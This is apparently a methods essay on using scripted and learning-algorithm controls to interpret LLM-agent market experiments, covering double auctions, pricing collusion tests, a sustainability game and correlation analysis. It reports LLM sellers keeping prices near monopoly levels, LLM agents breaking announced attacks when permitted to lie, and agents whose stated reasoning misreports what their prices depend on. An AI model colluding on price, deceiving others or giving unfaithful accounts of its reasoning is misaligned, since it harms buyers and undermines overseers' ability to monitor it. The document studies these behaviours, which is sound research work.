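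Three kinds of trader took part, under five patterns of supply and demand. The humans were graduate business students, who had four minutes for each trading period. The "zero-intelligence unconstrained" programs picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200 with equal probability, so a buyer could pay 150 for something worth 80 to it. The "zero-intelligence constrained" programs also picked prices at random, but a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind of program observed the market, remembered anything or learned. Computer markets ran for 30 seconds, and the software picked traders at random to name a price.

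According to Ladley, efficiency was close to 99% for both the humans and the constrained programs, and under 90% for the unconstrained programs. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) explain how random traders can manage this. In their example, the six highest values that buyers place on a unit are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six lowest seller costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The next buyer values a unit at 50 and the next seller has a cost of 60, so those two cannot trade with each other. Supply and demand balance at a price between 55 and 60.

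The buyer at 140 and the seller at 30 have the widest range of prices acceptable to both, so random draws pair them more often than any other two traders. They leave once they have traded, and if the others follow in order, the possible prices narrow from 30–140 for the first trade to 55–65 for the last. Prices approach the balancing point because the traders who could deal far from it have already left.

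Efficiency can also be high here even when a market misses a trade. The six trades are worth 110, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, or 360 in total, so a market that misses only the smallest still scores 97%.

### The objections

Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject both main conclusions, about prices and about the source of the efficiency.

The median standard deviation of trade prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for humans, and 1.74 for a simple model of traders who form beliefs from past bids and trades. Human traders find a price and stay near it in later periods, whereas the random traders' prices are as scattered at the start of each period as before. Whether random traders perform as well as humans therefore depends on the measure. They are as efficient, but their prices vary about five times as much.

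They also dispute who imposes the no-loss rule. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Market rules can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But if she has 200, there is no reason for them to stop her from bidding 200 for something worth 80 to her, and no way to enforce such a limit, since that value is private. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes the trader, who refuses any deal that would leave her worse off. Economists call this *individual rationality*. Efficiency fell when the programs lacked it, so some of the efficiency that Gode and Sunder credited to the market came from the traders' behaviour.

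Sunder argues that the no-loss condition is so weak that it hardly differs from the limits markets do impose. It is weak compared with maximising profit. But Gjerstad and Shachat are right that it comes from the agents rather than the market, and *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that these agents are more rational than people had believed.

A third problem was hidden in the market software, which cancelled every other outstanding bid and ask whenever two traders made a deal. The remaining traders then had to draw new random prices. Gode and Sunder mentioned this as one of three simplifications. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (*Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, 2008) repeated the experiment with and without this "resampling", running each version 500 times with 200 traders. Average efficiency was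 91.0% with resampling and 49.7% without it, and the worst run with resampling (75.9%) was more efficient than the best run without it (68.4%).

Without resampling, each trader names one random price and can't change it. A buyer who values a unit at 90 and bids 10 will probably never trade. These missed trades accounted for nearly all of the lost efficiency. The high score therefore depended on giving random traders many attempts, and they get far fewer in a market that leaves old orders standing. LiCalzi and colleagues don't think this refutes the broader idea that good rules can make up for poor traders, and they found that cancelling orders after only some of the trades can be enough.

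Whether a market keeps old orders after each trade can reverse a comparison between simple and sophisticated agents. LiCalzi and Pellizzari, in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, report that traders who learn do much better than random ones when old orders stay, and slightly worse when each trade clears them. A researcher who tested only one version would have drawn a confident conclusion about the value of learning that the other version contradicts.

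This matters for LLM experiments because a script can build in the result it is supposed to test. For example, four copies of the scripted seller that prices one cent below its cheapest rival, but never below 1.10, will undercut one another down to 1.10 and stay there. The control world's price is then 1.10 because the programmer chose that floor. If the programmer had chosen 1.20, the "effect of the LLMs" would be ten cents smaller. Before attributing a control world's outcome to the environment, it is worth changing each number in the script and each software detail chosen for convenience to see whether the outcome changes too.

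When a script matches LLM agents in one environment, the next step is to find an environment where the script can't reach the result in the same way, and see whether the LLM agents still reach it. Brewer and colleagues ran this kind of test on human and random traders. If random traders reach the competitive price only because the keenest buyers and lowest-cost sellers leave first, their prices should not converge when supply and demand stay constant. The researchers built a market in which, as soon as one trader used up a value or a cost, the software passed it on to another trader. Prices among humans still converged on the competitive level, but prices among the random programs did not. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found a simpler test. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the random traders' average price can miss the equilibrium by a wide margin, in a direction that probability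 theory predicts.

### Matching information, actions, constraints and pace

The no-loss rule and the resampling rule show how a comparison can vary more than the researcher intended. A scripted agent should have the same information, permitted actions, constraints and number of chances to act as the LLM agent it stands in for.

It can be hard to give a best-response script the same information as the LLM sellers, because the script needs to know how customers react to prices. If the LLM sellers have to estimate this from past sales, a script with the demand formula built in has an advantage, and some of the difference in behaviour will arise because the LLMs don't know the formula. To avoid this, the script can estimate demand by applying a fixed formula to the same sales table that appears in the LLM's prompt.

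The permitted actions depend on details such as whether prices can include fractions of a cent and whether an agent may sit out a round. Messages are actions too, so if the LLM agents can talk, the script also needs to send messages, even if it only sends a fixed sentence.

Constraints should be built into the environment so that they apply to every agent. To make selling below cost impossible, for example, the market software should reject such offers from both LLMs and scripts. If the rule exists only in the script, any loss-making sale by an LLM will look like strange behaviour, when the LLM was only doing something the script wasn't allowed to do.

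Unequal numbers of chances to act are easy to overlook but cause trouble, as a recent comparison in radio spectrum trading shows. Abognah and Basir (2026), in *BLAST*, built a market in which one seller offered 25 blocks of spectrum to three buyers over 100 time steps. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In one scenario, the buyers valued spectrum at $10, $15 and $20 per megahertz. They also ran the same market with scripted agents for comparison. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, each scripted buyer bid a fixed fraction of its valuation, which is two thirds when there are three buyers.

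The LLM agents made 84 transactions in that auction, compared with 25 for the scripts. Abognah and Basir take this as a sign of active price discovery. But a rule in their script prevented it from bidding again on a block while an earlier offer was still open, which may explain much of the difference in activity. The 84 transactions also include bids that led to no sale, and only 33 trades went through. The LLM market captured 48.1% of the available gains, compared with 56.6% for the scripted market.

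These figures don't show whether the LLMs bid worse or only bid more often. The number of attempts can have a large effect, since repeated draws alone nearly doubled the random traders' efficiency in the double auction. In the spectrum market, more transactions did not always go with smaller gains. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the LLM agents again made more transactions (54 against 22) but captured more of the gains (64.9% against 55.4%). With three equally keen buyers, they made 103 transactions against 25 and captured less (71.0% against 75.0%).

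The efficiency percentages are harder to compare than dollar totals would have been, because the benchmark in the denominator varied between runs. In the first-price auction with equally keen buyers, LLMs and scripts both scored 75.0%, although the scripted market produced gains of $3,975 and the LLM market $3,525.

A researcher can equalise the pace by recording when an LLM agent acted in one run and having a script act at the same times in another. This rules out activity as an explanation for differences between the agent and the script, but it would also hide misbehaviour that consists of flooding the market with bids. Running the script once at its own pace and once at the LLM's covers both possibilities. The difference between the two scripted runs is then the effect of activity alone.

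### Scripts in the sustainability game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* uses a large and varied set of scripts. Twenty agents are connected in a random network, each with about five neighbours. Every agent starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of military force. In each of up to 40 turns, it decides what to build and whether to attack one neighbour and steal some of its industry. Polluting industry depletes a shared biosphere, and so does any military force not offset by clean industry. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses.

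The researchers ran the LLM agents on GPT-5 mini and falsely told them in their prompts that clean industry could restore the biosphere. They varied whether the agents saw their neighbours' holdings, announced whom they would attack next, were allowed to lie, and saw how truthful each neighbour had been in the past.

Ten numbers determined what a scripted agent did. Seven set what it preferred to build, and the other three set how rich a target it preferred to attack, how much force it would risk, and how likely it was to go ahead with an attack. Because all 20 agents in a run shared the same randomly drawn numbers, the researchers could trace any difference between two scripted runs to the rule. For each LLM experiment, they then kept the 1% of scripted runs that matched it most closely. They measured closeness by combining the average percentage error in the paths of the biosphere and the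 three kinds of block with the difference in attacks per agent per turn.

The selected rules clustered around particular levels of aggression, risk and opportunism, and could reproduce overall trends in resources and attacks. A population of identical agents with ten fixed preferences and no language can follow roughly the same course as a population of LLMs, so the broad course of the game is not evidence of sophisticated strategy.

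But the scripts did not capture how the LLM agents' behaviour changed with the prompt, and some of those changes were large. Letting LLM agents see their neighbours' holdings almost tripled the number of attacks and raised the share of the biosphere that survived from 3.5% to 22.6%. Allowing announcements cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40% to 7%.

The scripts could hardly have done better, because they had nothing that corresponded to the features the researchers switched on and off. They always used their neighbours' holdings to choose a target, even when the researchers compared them with LLM agents that could not see those holdings. A fairer script for the "blind" condition would pick its target at random. If attacks still tripled when scripted agents could see their neighbours' holdings, that information alone would explain the increase.

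The scripts also made no announcements, so the study's main finding has no control. LLM agents' next actions did not match 44% of their announcements when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. The researchers counted each mismatch as a lie.

An honest script could fail that test. Suppose it announces the neighbour it would attack under present conditions, then applies the same rule again next turn. If that neighbour has since armed itself or lost its industry to somebody else, the rule could pick another target, and the script would count as a liar even though it deceived no one. At the other extreme, an agent that names one of five neighbours at random and then attacks one of the five at random would break 80% of its announcements. It is hard to tell how much of the 44% was deception without knowing how often an honest script would break its announcements.

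Permission to lie doubled the share of cases in which an agent named one target and attacked another, from 17% to 34%. The shifting board does not easily explain this increase, because it shifts in both conditions. The clearest kind of betrayal, announcing peace and then attacking, made up no more than about 2% of announcements.

### Searching until a script fits

A drawback of keeping the best 1% of scripted runs is that it would select some runs even if the LLM agents were doing something that no rule of this kind could imitate.

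The more scripts a researcher tries, the more likely one is to match the LLM result by luck. Suppose an irrelevant rule has a 1 in 200 chance of landing close enough to that result to count as a match. The chance of at least one match is about 10% among 20 such rules and over 99% among 1,000. Rules with many adjustable numbers increase the risk, because different combinations can produce the same totals for different reasons. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which means that a model fits chance patterns in the data used to choose it and then fails on new data.

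The usual protection is to choose the script using one set of LLM runs and test whether it predicts what the agents do in another. The test is harder and more useful if the second set differs in some way, such as the prompt or the starting resources, than if it only repeats the same setup. The sustainability scripts matched overall trends but missed the effects of the prompt, a failure that testing with a different prompt would reveal.

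Two runs of the same LLM agents under the same prompt will differ by chance, and a script should not be expected to match an LLM run more closely than another LLM run does. Researchers can measure how much LLM runs differ from each other and use that to set the standard for a match before looking at any scripts.

The search can also go wrong in the other direction. Someone who wants LLM sellers to look like a cartel can try scripts until one charges a very low price, then report the gap between that price and the LLMs' prices. To clear the LLMs instead, they can use a script that follows its highest-priced rival. Researchers can prevent both by choosing the scripts before seeing the LLM results or by reporting every script they tried.

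Using a family of related scripts makes it easy to report results for every script. Cliff (2021) describes a random trader whose behaviour depends on one adjustable number, so a researcher can run it across that number's whole range and plot the outcomes as a curve. If every scripted seller in such a family settles between 1.30 and 1.50, LLM sellers at 1.91 are clearly unusual, whichever script is used for comparison. If the scripts range from 1.30 to 2.00, 1.91 is unremarkable, and comparing it with only one script would have been misleading.

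## Checking for coordination on price

Whether 1.91 is a high price depends on the market as well as on the scripts, so researchers usually convert such results to a *profit index*:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when all sellers charge the competitive price, and monopoly profit is what each earns when all charge the monopoly price.

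### A worked example

Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 sellers for 300 rounds in the two-seller version of Lee's market. Each unit costs 1 to make, each product has quality 2, and buying nothing has quality 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 sets how readily buyers switch to the cheaper product (the lower it is, the more readily they switch). If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of the buyers is

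q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing.

When both sellers charge 1.47, each serves 47% of buyers and earns 0.223. Neither can earn more by changing its own price alone, so this is the competitive price. When both charge 1.92, each serves only 36% of buyers but earns 0.337, the most they can earn together. Sellers who earn 0.30 each therefore score about 0.67.

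Two different prices produce that score. The sellers earn 0.30 each if both charge about 1.69 or about 2.15, because prices above the monopoly level drive buyers away. Reporting the price next to the index helps, as does looking at individual runs. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average price was 2.06, almost exactly the monopoly price for four sellers, yet the average profit index was only 0.35. Six of the 20 runs were near monopoly profit, eight had prices far above the monopoly level, and four were near competition.

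Suppose both sellers are scripts that copy each other's last price, and both start at 1.80. They stay at 1.80 forever, earn 0.327 each and score 0.9, although neither has a goal or a plan. Their score depends only on the starting price. They score 0 if they start at 1.47, and −1.6 if they start at 3.00.

Short-sighted best responders that start at 1.80 instead drop to 1.61, 1.53 and 1.50 in the next three rounds, then settle at 1.47 and score 0. If LLM sellers in this market scored 0.85, comparing them with the copying scripts would suggest that they had not raised prices at all, while comparing them with the best responders would suggest that they had caused the whole markup. Best responders are the better control here because copiers match a price cut after one round, which limits the gain from undercutting them.

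### What learning algorithms do

Learning algorithms are a useful second comparison because they adjust their prices to increase profit, without a programmer choosing the price. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in a simpler market, where two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 each. Buyers want 1,000 units per round at any price up to 0.36. The cheaper seller supplies them all, or each seller supplies half if the prices are equal. Sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, and the lowest three, up to 0.126, count as competitive. The researchers ran all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself, ten times for 10 million rounds, and 25 of the 28 ended at competitive prices.

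The clearest exception was UCB against itself, where prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the price ceiling). This scale is not comparable to the profit index, which starts at competitive profit. UCB tracks the average profit from each price and adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. It uses no information about its rival's price, so it cannot be threatening or rewarding its rival.

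*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that offers a likely explanation. Two identical algorithms that make no random choices always try the same prices at the same time, so they never discover what undercutting would earn. In this market, two sellers that always post the same price would each earn 65 at a price of 0.23 and 130 at the ceiling. The ceiling therefore looks best, although a seller that alone priced one step below it would earn 247.

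Bichler and colleagues also calculated how much each pair could gain if each seller switched to its best fixed price while its rival behaved as before. The combined gain was 217 per round for the UCB pair, compared with at most 7.1 for the 25 competitive pairings. A large gain shows that the sellers are not competing for immediate profit, but members of a cartel would pass it up deliberately. UCB's code is better evidence that this pair was making a mistake.

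Most of the LLM runs lasted between 300 and 2,000 rounds, far too few for the slower learning algorithms to settle. Stopping both kinds of agent at round 300 could make learning algorithms that were still exploring look like a cartel.

### Simple rules against an LLM

Bichler and colleagues used fixed prices and simple pricing rules as further controls. One rule raised the price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. A seller running on Gemini 3 Flash matched this rule's price from round 3, and both prices reached the ceiling in round 21 and stayed there.

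Two copies of the rule could produce this result without an LLM, even though it looks like an LLM leading a script into a tacit agreement. If the copies start at the same price, both make sales, so both raise their prices until they reach the ceiling. If they start two steps apart, they meet in the middle and then climb together. If they start one step apart, they swap prices forever. The control world could therefore end at the monopoly price or close to cost, depending on a single step in one starting price.

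The undercutting rule, which priced one step below its rival's last price, gave a clearer result. Two copies of the rule would drive the price down to cost within about 20 rounds. When an LLM replaced one copy, the two sellers together earned 69% of monopoly profit over 86 rounds, and the LLM took 84% of what they earned. It raised its price back to the ceiling every five rounds and then cut it ahead of the rule. Both matches were run only once.

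A scripted seller with a fixed price is the easiest control to interpret. If that seller always charges 0.36, the most profitable reply is 0.347, one price step lower. An LLM that charges 0.347 is therefore pricing as a short-sighted profit-seeker would, even though the price is close to the monopoly level.

### The same model with different inputs

Buyers kept only 15% of the available surplus (the difference between the most they would pay and what the goods cost to make) when LLM sellers had raw price histories, and 95% when the sellers had summaries. The sellers with summaries were also asked for a set of price probabilities instead of a single price.

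To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in the market from the worked example, with five runs of each version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup over the competitive price, as did summarising the history, and doing both lowered it further. With all the changes together, including less frequent decisions, the price was 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Individual runs varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the information given to the agents clearly mattered more than the form of their answers.

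Lee notes that seemingly harmless changes in prompt wording also affected how far Fish and colleagues' sellers raised prices. A finding of high or low prices therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and history format, and a scripted control should receive its information in the same form.

Bichler and colleagues also tried replacing the summary-reading LLM with a simpler search algorithm, which mostly kept its previous price probabilities, shifted them towards recently profitable prices, and tried only a few higher ones. In 70 matched games against the same opponents, the algorithm's final price differed from the LLM's by 0.020 on average, while the errors for the alternative rules ranged from 0.033 to 0.074. The algorithm does not model its rival, so pricing like this LLM's does not require modelling the rival. But the researchers did not design the algorithm to imitate the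 LLM sellers that kept prices high, which are the ones an investigator would most want to explain.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a script that cannot react to its rivals can still produce near-monopoly prices when its rival is a competent learner. Such a script is therefore not a reliable baseline for competitive pricing, even though it cannot punish a price cut.

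Their result concerns *no-regret* algorithms. Over a long enough run, such an algorithm earns on average at least about as much profit as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers choose the cheaper one at any price up to 1. The competitive price is close to 0. One seller is a script that picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round. If the other seller charges p, it makes the sale when the script's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.50, so a no-regret learner in this position settles on that price. Buyers then pay the lower of the two prices, which averages 0.375. On average, the learner earns 0.25 per round and the script earns 0.125.

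A different fixed distribution raises prices much further. Suppose the chance that the script draws a price above p is v/p, for any p between v and 1. Every price in that range then earns the learner the same profit, v, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best choice. When the learner charges that price, the script makes the sale whenever it draws a lower one, and earns v × ln(1/v) on average. The script's average profit is highest when v = 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price.

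Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically in markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their proof covers every no-regret learner but guarantees much less profit, only about 0.01 per round for the script with equally likely prices.

Prices stay high here without threats between sellers and without either seller failing to maximise profit, although economists have often held that one of these must be the cause. The script follows the same distribution whatever its rival does, so there is no threat of retaliation, and the learner does as well as it can against that distribution. For a stricter class of learners, called no-swap-regret, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. When two learners of a common no-regret type face each other, however, prices become competitive.

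This is a serious problem for mixed worlds. An LLM that charges high prices beside a randomly pricing script may just be choosing the most profitable response to the script's prices. A researcher can check by replacing the LLM with a standard no-regret learner. If prices stay just as high, the LLM is not needed to explain them.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proposes judging each seller separately. For every price a seller has used, an auditor calculates how much more a different price would have earned in the same rounds. If this gain, called *swap regret*, shrinks towards zero over time, the seller counts as competitive. The random script with equally likely prices fails because it earns 0.125 when it could earn nearly 0.50 by always pricing just below the learner. The copying scripts at 1.80 also fail, because either could earn 0.364 instead of 0.327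 by charging 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.80.

This test identifies sellers that are not competing but does not show why. Hartline points out that a seller who deliberately leads the market to a high price looks the same as one who sets a high price out of ignorance. The test can also miss high prices when the auditor does not know the sellers' costs. Hartline cites a simulation in which the prices of Q-learning sellers looked like those of competing firms with higher costs. A researcher knows the costs in a simulation, but an auditor of a real petrol market may have to estimate them.

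### Markets with different kinds of seller

Most experiments fill a market with copies of one model. Lee also tested mixed markets, some with two sellers from each of two models, covering every pairing of four models, and one with a single seller from each of the four. The average profit index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

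Scores for individual mixtures varied widely around the average. The mixture of Gemini and Claude scored 0.92, compared with an average of 0.76 for their single-model markets. Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.73, compared with 0.48. Neither increase remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven mixtures. The market with one seller of each model scored 0.02, and Lee found it significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

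The seller that keeps prices high may not be the one that earns the most. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers that shared a market with Gemini earned more than it did by pricing a few cents lower. A researcher who starts by replacing the most profitable seller with a script could therefore remove a follower and leave the source of the high prices in place.

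*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also varies the sellers' goals and information. Its sellers run on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. "Patient" sellers are prompted to maximise profit over a longer period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| Two short-sighted LLMs | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| One LLM with more market data and one with less | 7% |
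| One larger and one smaller patient LLM | 21% |
| One patient LLM and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient LLM and one frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

These percentages compare prices, so they differ from profit-index scores. In the market from the worked example, a price 22% above the competitive level would be 1.80, which scores 0.9 on the index. The percentages are also hard to compare between markets with different numbers of sellers. In the same kind of market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so the rise from 22% to 36% doesn't necessarily mean that three sellers coordinated better than two.

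The short-sighted pair is a particularly good control because it uses the same model and market and differs only in its goal. It charged competitive prices, so neither the market rules nor an inability to find the competitive price explains the 22%. The cause could be strategy, or a habit triggered by words about the long run.

A frozen Q-learner no longer updates its behaviour, so it is a scripted agent. Replacing one of the two patient LLMs with one removed nearly all the markup. The study attributes this to incompatible algorithms, because Q-learners cannot interpret the pricing patterns that LLMs use to establish cooperation. But the frozen seller may have charged low prices that the LLM had to match. Running two frozen Q-learners together would show what prices they set without an LLM.

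### When LLMs miss the competitive price

A high price is weaker evidence of coordination if LLMs often miss the competitive price even when they aren't coordinating. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) tested whether they do by repeating a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith with LLMs in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a double auction, each knowing only their own value or cost. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00 with six trades. The researchers ran ten markets of five rounds with each of three models.

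| Traders | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Smith's human traders | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

Dispersion measures how far individual trade prices were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily closer to the competitive outcome, and it still did worse than the human traders. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round, partly because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting a deal.

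Some prices were too high and others too low, which is not the pattern a sellers' cartel would produce. Struski and colleagues argue that high prices and small undercuts are therefore harder to attribute to collusion than economists usually assume. The profit index makes such errors look large. Gemini's final price was 12% too high, and in the two-seller example an error of that size would give a price of 1.65 and a profit index score of about 0.58.

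A double auction differs from a market where sellers post prices, so LLMs may not make the same errors in both. The sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* came within 5% of the competitive price when asked to find it for a single round. This check is worth running before any test for collusion. If LLM sellers cannot find the competitive price when they have no later rounds to consider, their prices over 200 rounds are weak evidence of whether they coordinated. In the double auction, random traders that never accept a loss would show how much of the inefficiency came from the trading rules.

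### Reading the agents' reasoning

LLM sellers often explain their prices, and reading those explanations might be an easier way to check for coordination than building control worlds. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026; a different Lee) tested whether this works. They ran nine LLMs for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers, using the same costs and product quality as in the worked example.

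For the two-seller markets, a separate LLM extracted causal claims from each seller's reasoning, such as that a rival's price affected its own. The researchers tested these claims against the data by checking whether past values of one variable helped to predict another. They also checked whether the sellers' stated intentions to compete or cooperate matched how they set prices. In the three-seller markets, they checked whether the rivals a seller mentioned were the ones whose past prices helped to predict its own.

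Sellers that gave accurate explanations did not necessarily price competitively. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misreported what its prices depended on. In the three-seller markets, GPT-5 most accurately described how the sellers influenced one another, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. A seller can truthfully say that it watches its rivals' prices whether it plans to undercut or match them.

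Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, and their results support this. But they overstate it in the subtitle, where they write that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. The most collusive model stated its cooperative intent, and an attentive reader could have noticed. The three-seller measure is also coarse, because three sellers can have only six links and mentioning a rival in 2% of rounds counts as one.

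Other experiments show that what sellers write can mislead. When four Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment kept their prices at 3.00, they described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit. Bichler and colleagues found that what sellers wrote depended heavily on what they saw. When sellers saw raw histories and rivals' prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed rivals' reactions, price wars or similar themes, compared with only 3–6% when they saw summaries and rivals' prices were hidden.

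Putting a single LLM seller in a market with scripts that charge fixed prices would provide a negative control for the LLM's notes. If the LLM writes about successful cooperation as often there as it does in a market of LLMs, such notes are poor evidence of a cartel.

### Comparing the three kinds of world

The comparison is most informative when a researcher runs the same market with short-sighted best responders, with learning algorithms and with LLM sellers. The learning algorithms need enough rounds to settle, and the table assumes they had enough.

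| Best-response scripts | Learning algorithms | LLM sellers | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Competitive | High prices and profits | Something about the LLM sellers raises prices. It could be coordination, a shared habit or pricing errors. |
| Competitive | High prices | High prices and profits | High prices do not require a language model. The learners may be exploring in step or may have learned to retaliate. |
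| High prices | High prices | High prices | The market rules may be responsible, or the researcher may have miscalculated the competitive price. |
| Competitive | Competitive | High prices, low profits | The LLM sellers are overpricing. Buyers pay more, but the sellers do not gain as a cartel would. |
| Competitive | Competitive | High prices only beside a fixed script | The script's prices may be holding the market up. |
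| Competitive | Competitive | Competitive | There is no sign of price coordination with this prompt, history format and number of sellers. |

Running the same LLMs again with a prompt that tells them to care only about the current round can help explain the pattern in the top row. If their prices become competitive, pricing errors are a less likely explanation.

Lee's four Claude sellers fit either of the top two rows, because Lee did not run learning algorithms in the four-seller market. Q-learning sellers kept prices above the competitive level in the two-seller version, so the high prices may not depend on an LLM. Replacing all four Claude sellers with Q-learners would help to decide between the two rows, and forcing one Claude seller to cut its price would test whether the others punish it.

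## Checking whether agents respond to each other or only to the same cues

Sellers whose prices rise together may be reacting to one another or to a *common cause*, such as the same news. LLM agents are especially prone to moving together because of a common cause, since copies of one model tend to react to the same text in the same way.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured how strong the effect can be. Agents in groups of four each decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. A group did best if a third of its members took part. Each prompt also contained an irrelevant identifier, a long random number.

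When the four agents had different identifiers, their groups did about as well as they would have by choosing independently at random. When all four had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The agents mostly behaved as if they took part when the identifier was in the lowest third of its possible range. Even when they were told to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% and 69% of groups were unanimous.

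Mixing models may not solve the problem. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in at least 91% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance.

### Two scripts and one signal

Suppose two scripted sellers start from a price of 1.50. In each round, both read the same demand report, which is equally likely to be good or bad. They add 10 cents if it is good and subtract 10 cents if it is bad. Each seller then tosses its own coin and adds or subtracts another 5 cents. Neither sees the other's price.

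Their prices have a correlation of 0.80, where 1 means moving in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. The report contributes 10² = 100 to the variance of each price and the coin contributes 5² = 25, so the report accounts for 100/125 = 0.80 of the variance. If an analyst subtracts the effect of the report, only the coin tosses remain, and their correlation is zero.

Now the second seller reacts to the first. It works out the first seller's coin toss from the previous round's price and report, then moves its own price half as far in the same direction.

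| Correlation between the sellers | Neither reacts | Second seller reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in the same round | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Same round, after removing the report | 0 | 0 |
| Second seller's price and first seller's previous price, after removing the report | 0 | 0.45 |

The raw correlation is slightly lower when one seller reacts to the other. The reaction becomes clear only when the analyst removes the report and looks at the previous round.

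Removing a cue is harder when the analyst doesn't know how the agents use it. Suppose two agents that never interacted both followed the lowest-third rule exactly, and the analyst subtracted the best straight-line fit of their choices to the identifier. A third of the variance in each agent's choices would remain, and the residuals would be identical, so the analyst would find a perfect correlation between the two agents.

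Subtracting the effect of shared cues can also remove too much. In a pricing market, the shared cue is often the table of past prices, so subtracting everything those prices predict would also subtract the sellers' reactions to each other.

Agents can coordinate through a cue without any contact, like two people trying to meet in Paris who both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes models that give the same answer by default from models that do so strategically, and finds that LLMs do match strategically. One way to tell the two apart is to compare the agents' choices with and without a reward for matching.

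Varying the cue, where possible, is safer than trying to subtract its effect. Ezaki and colleagues varied it by giving some groups a shared identifier and others private ones, and they saw the difference between the groups without needing to know the agents' rule.

### Shuffling the data

A correlation left over after removing the cue may still be due to chance. To check, analysts commonly shuffle the order of one agent's rounds many times and recalculate the correlation each time. The shuffled results form a *null distribution*, the range of values to expect if there were no relationship. If the real correlation is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the analyst counts it as evidence of a relationship.

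The result depends on which links the scrambling breaks. In the example, scrambling the second seller's rounds breaks its link to the demand report as well as to the first seller. The scrambled correlations would cluster around zero, so the real correlation of 0.80 would look like very strong evidence of coordination, even though the sellers ignore each other.

A better shuffle swaps the second seller's prices only among rounds with the same report. This preserves the common cause, so the shuffled correlations cluster around 0.80 and the test correctly finds nothing unusual. Agents also tend to stay near their own previous prices. Shuffling single rounds destroys this pattern too, but shuffling blocks of consecutive rounds preserves some of it.

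### What a group predicts that its members do not

Correlations between pairs can miss patterns that involve a whole group. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the price rises in the next round if and only if their choices differ. Neither choice alone helps to predict whether the price will rise, but together they predict it perfectly.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here each agent's choice alone gives 0 bits of information about the next price, while the two choices together give 1 bit. *Synergy* is information available only from the combination, and *redundancy* is information that several agents each provide.

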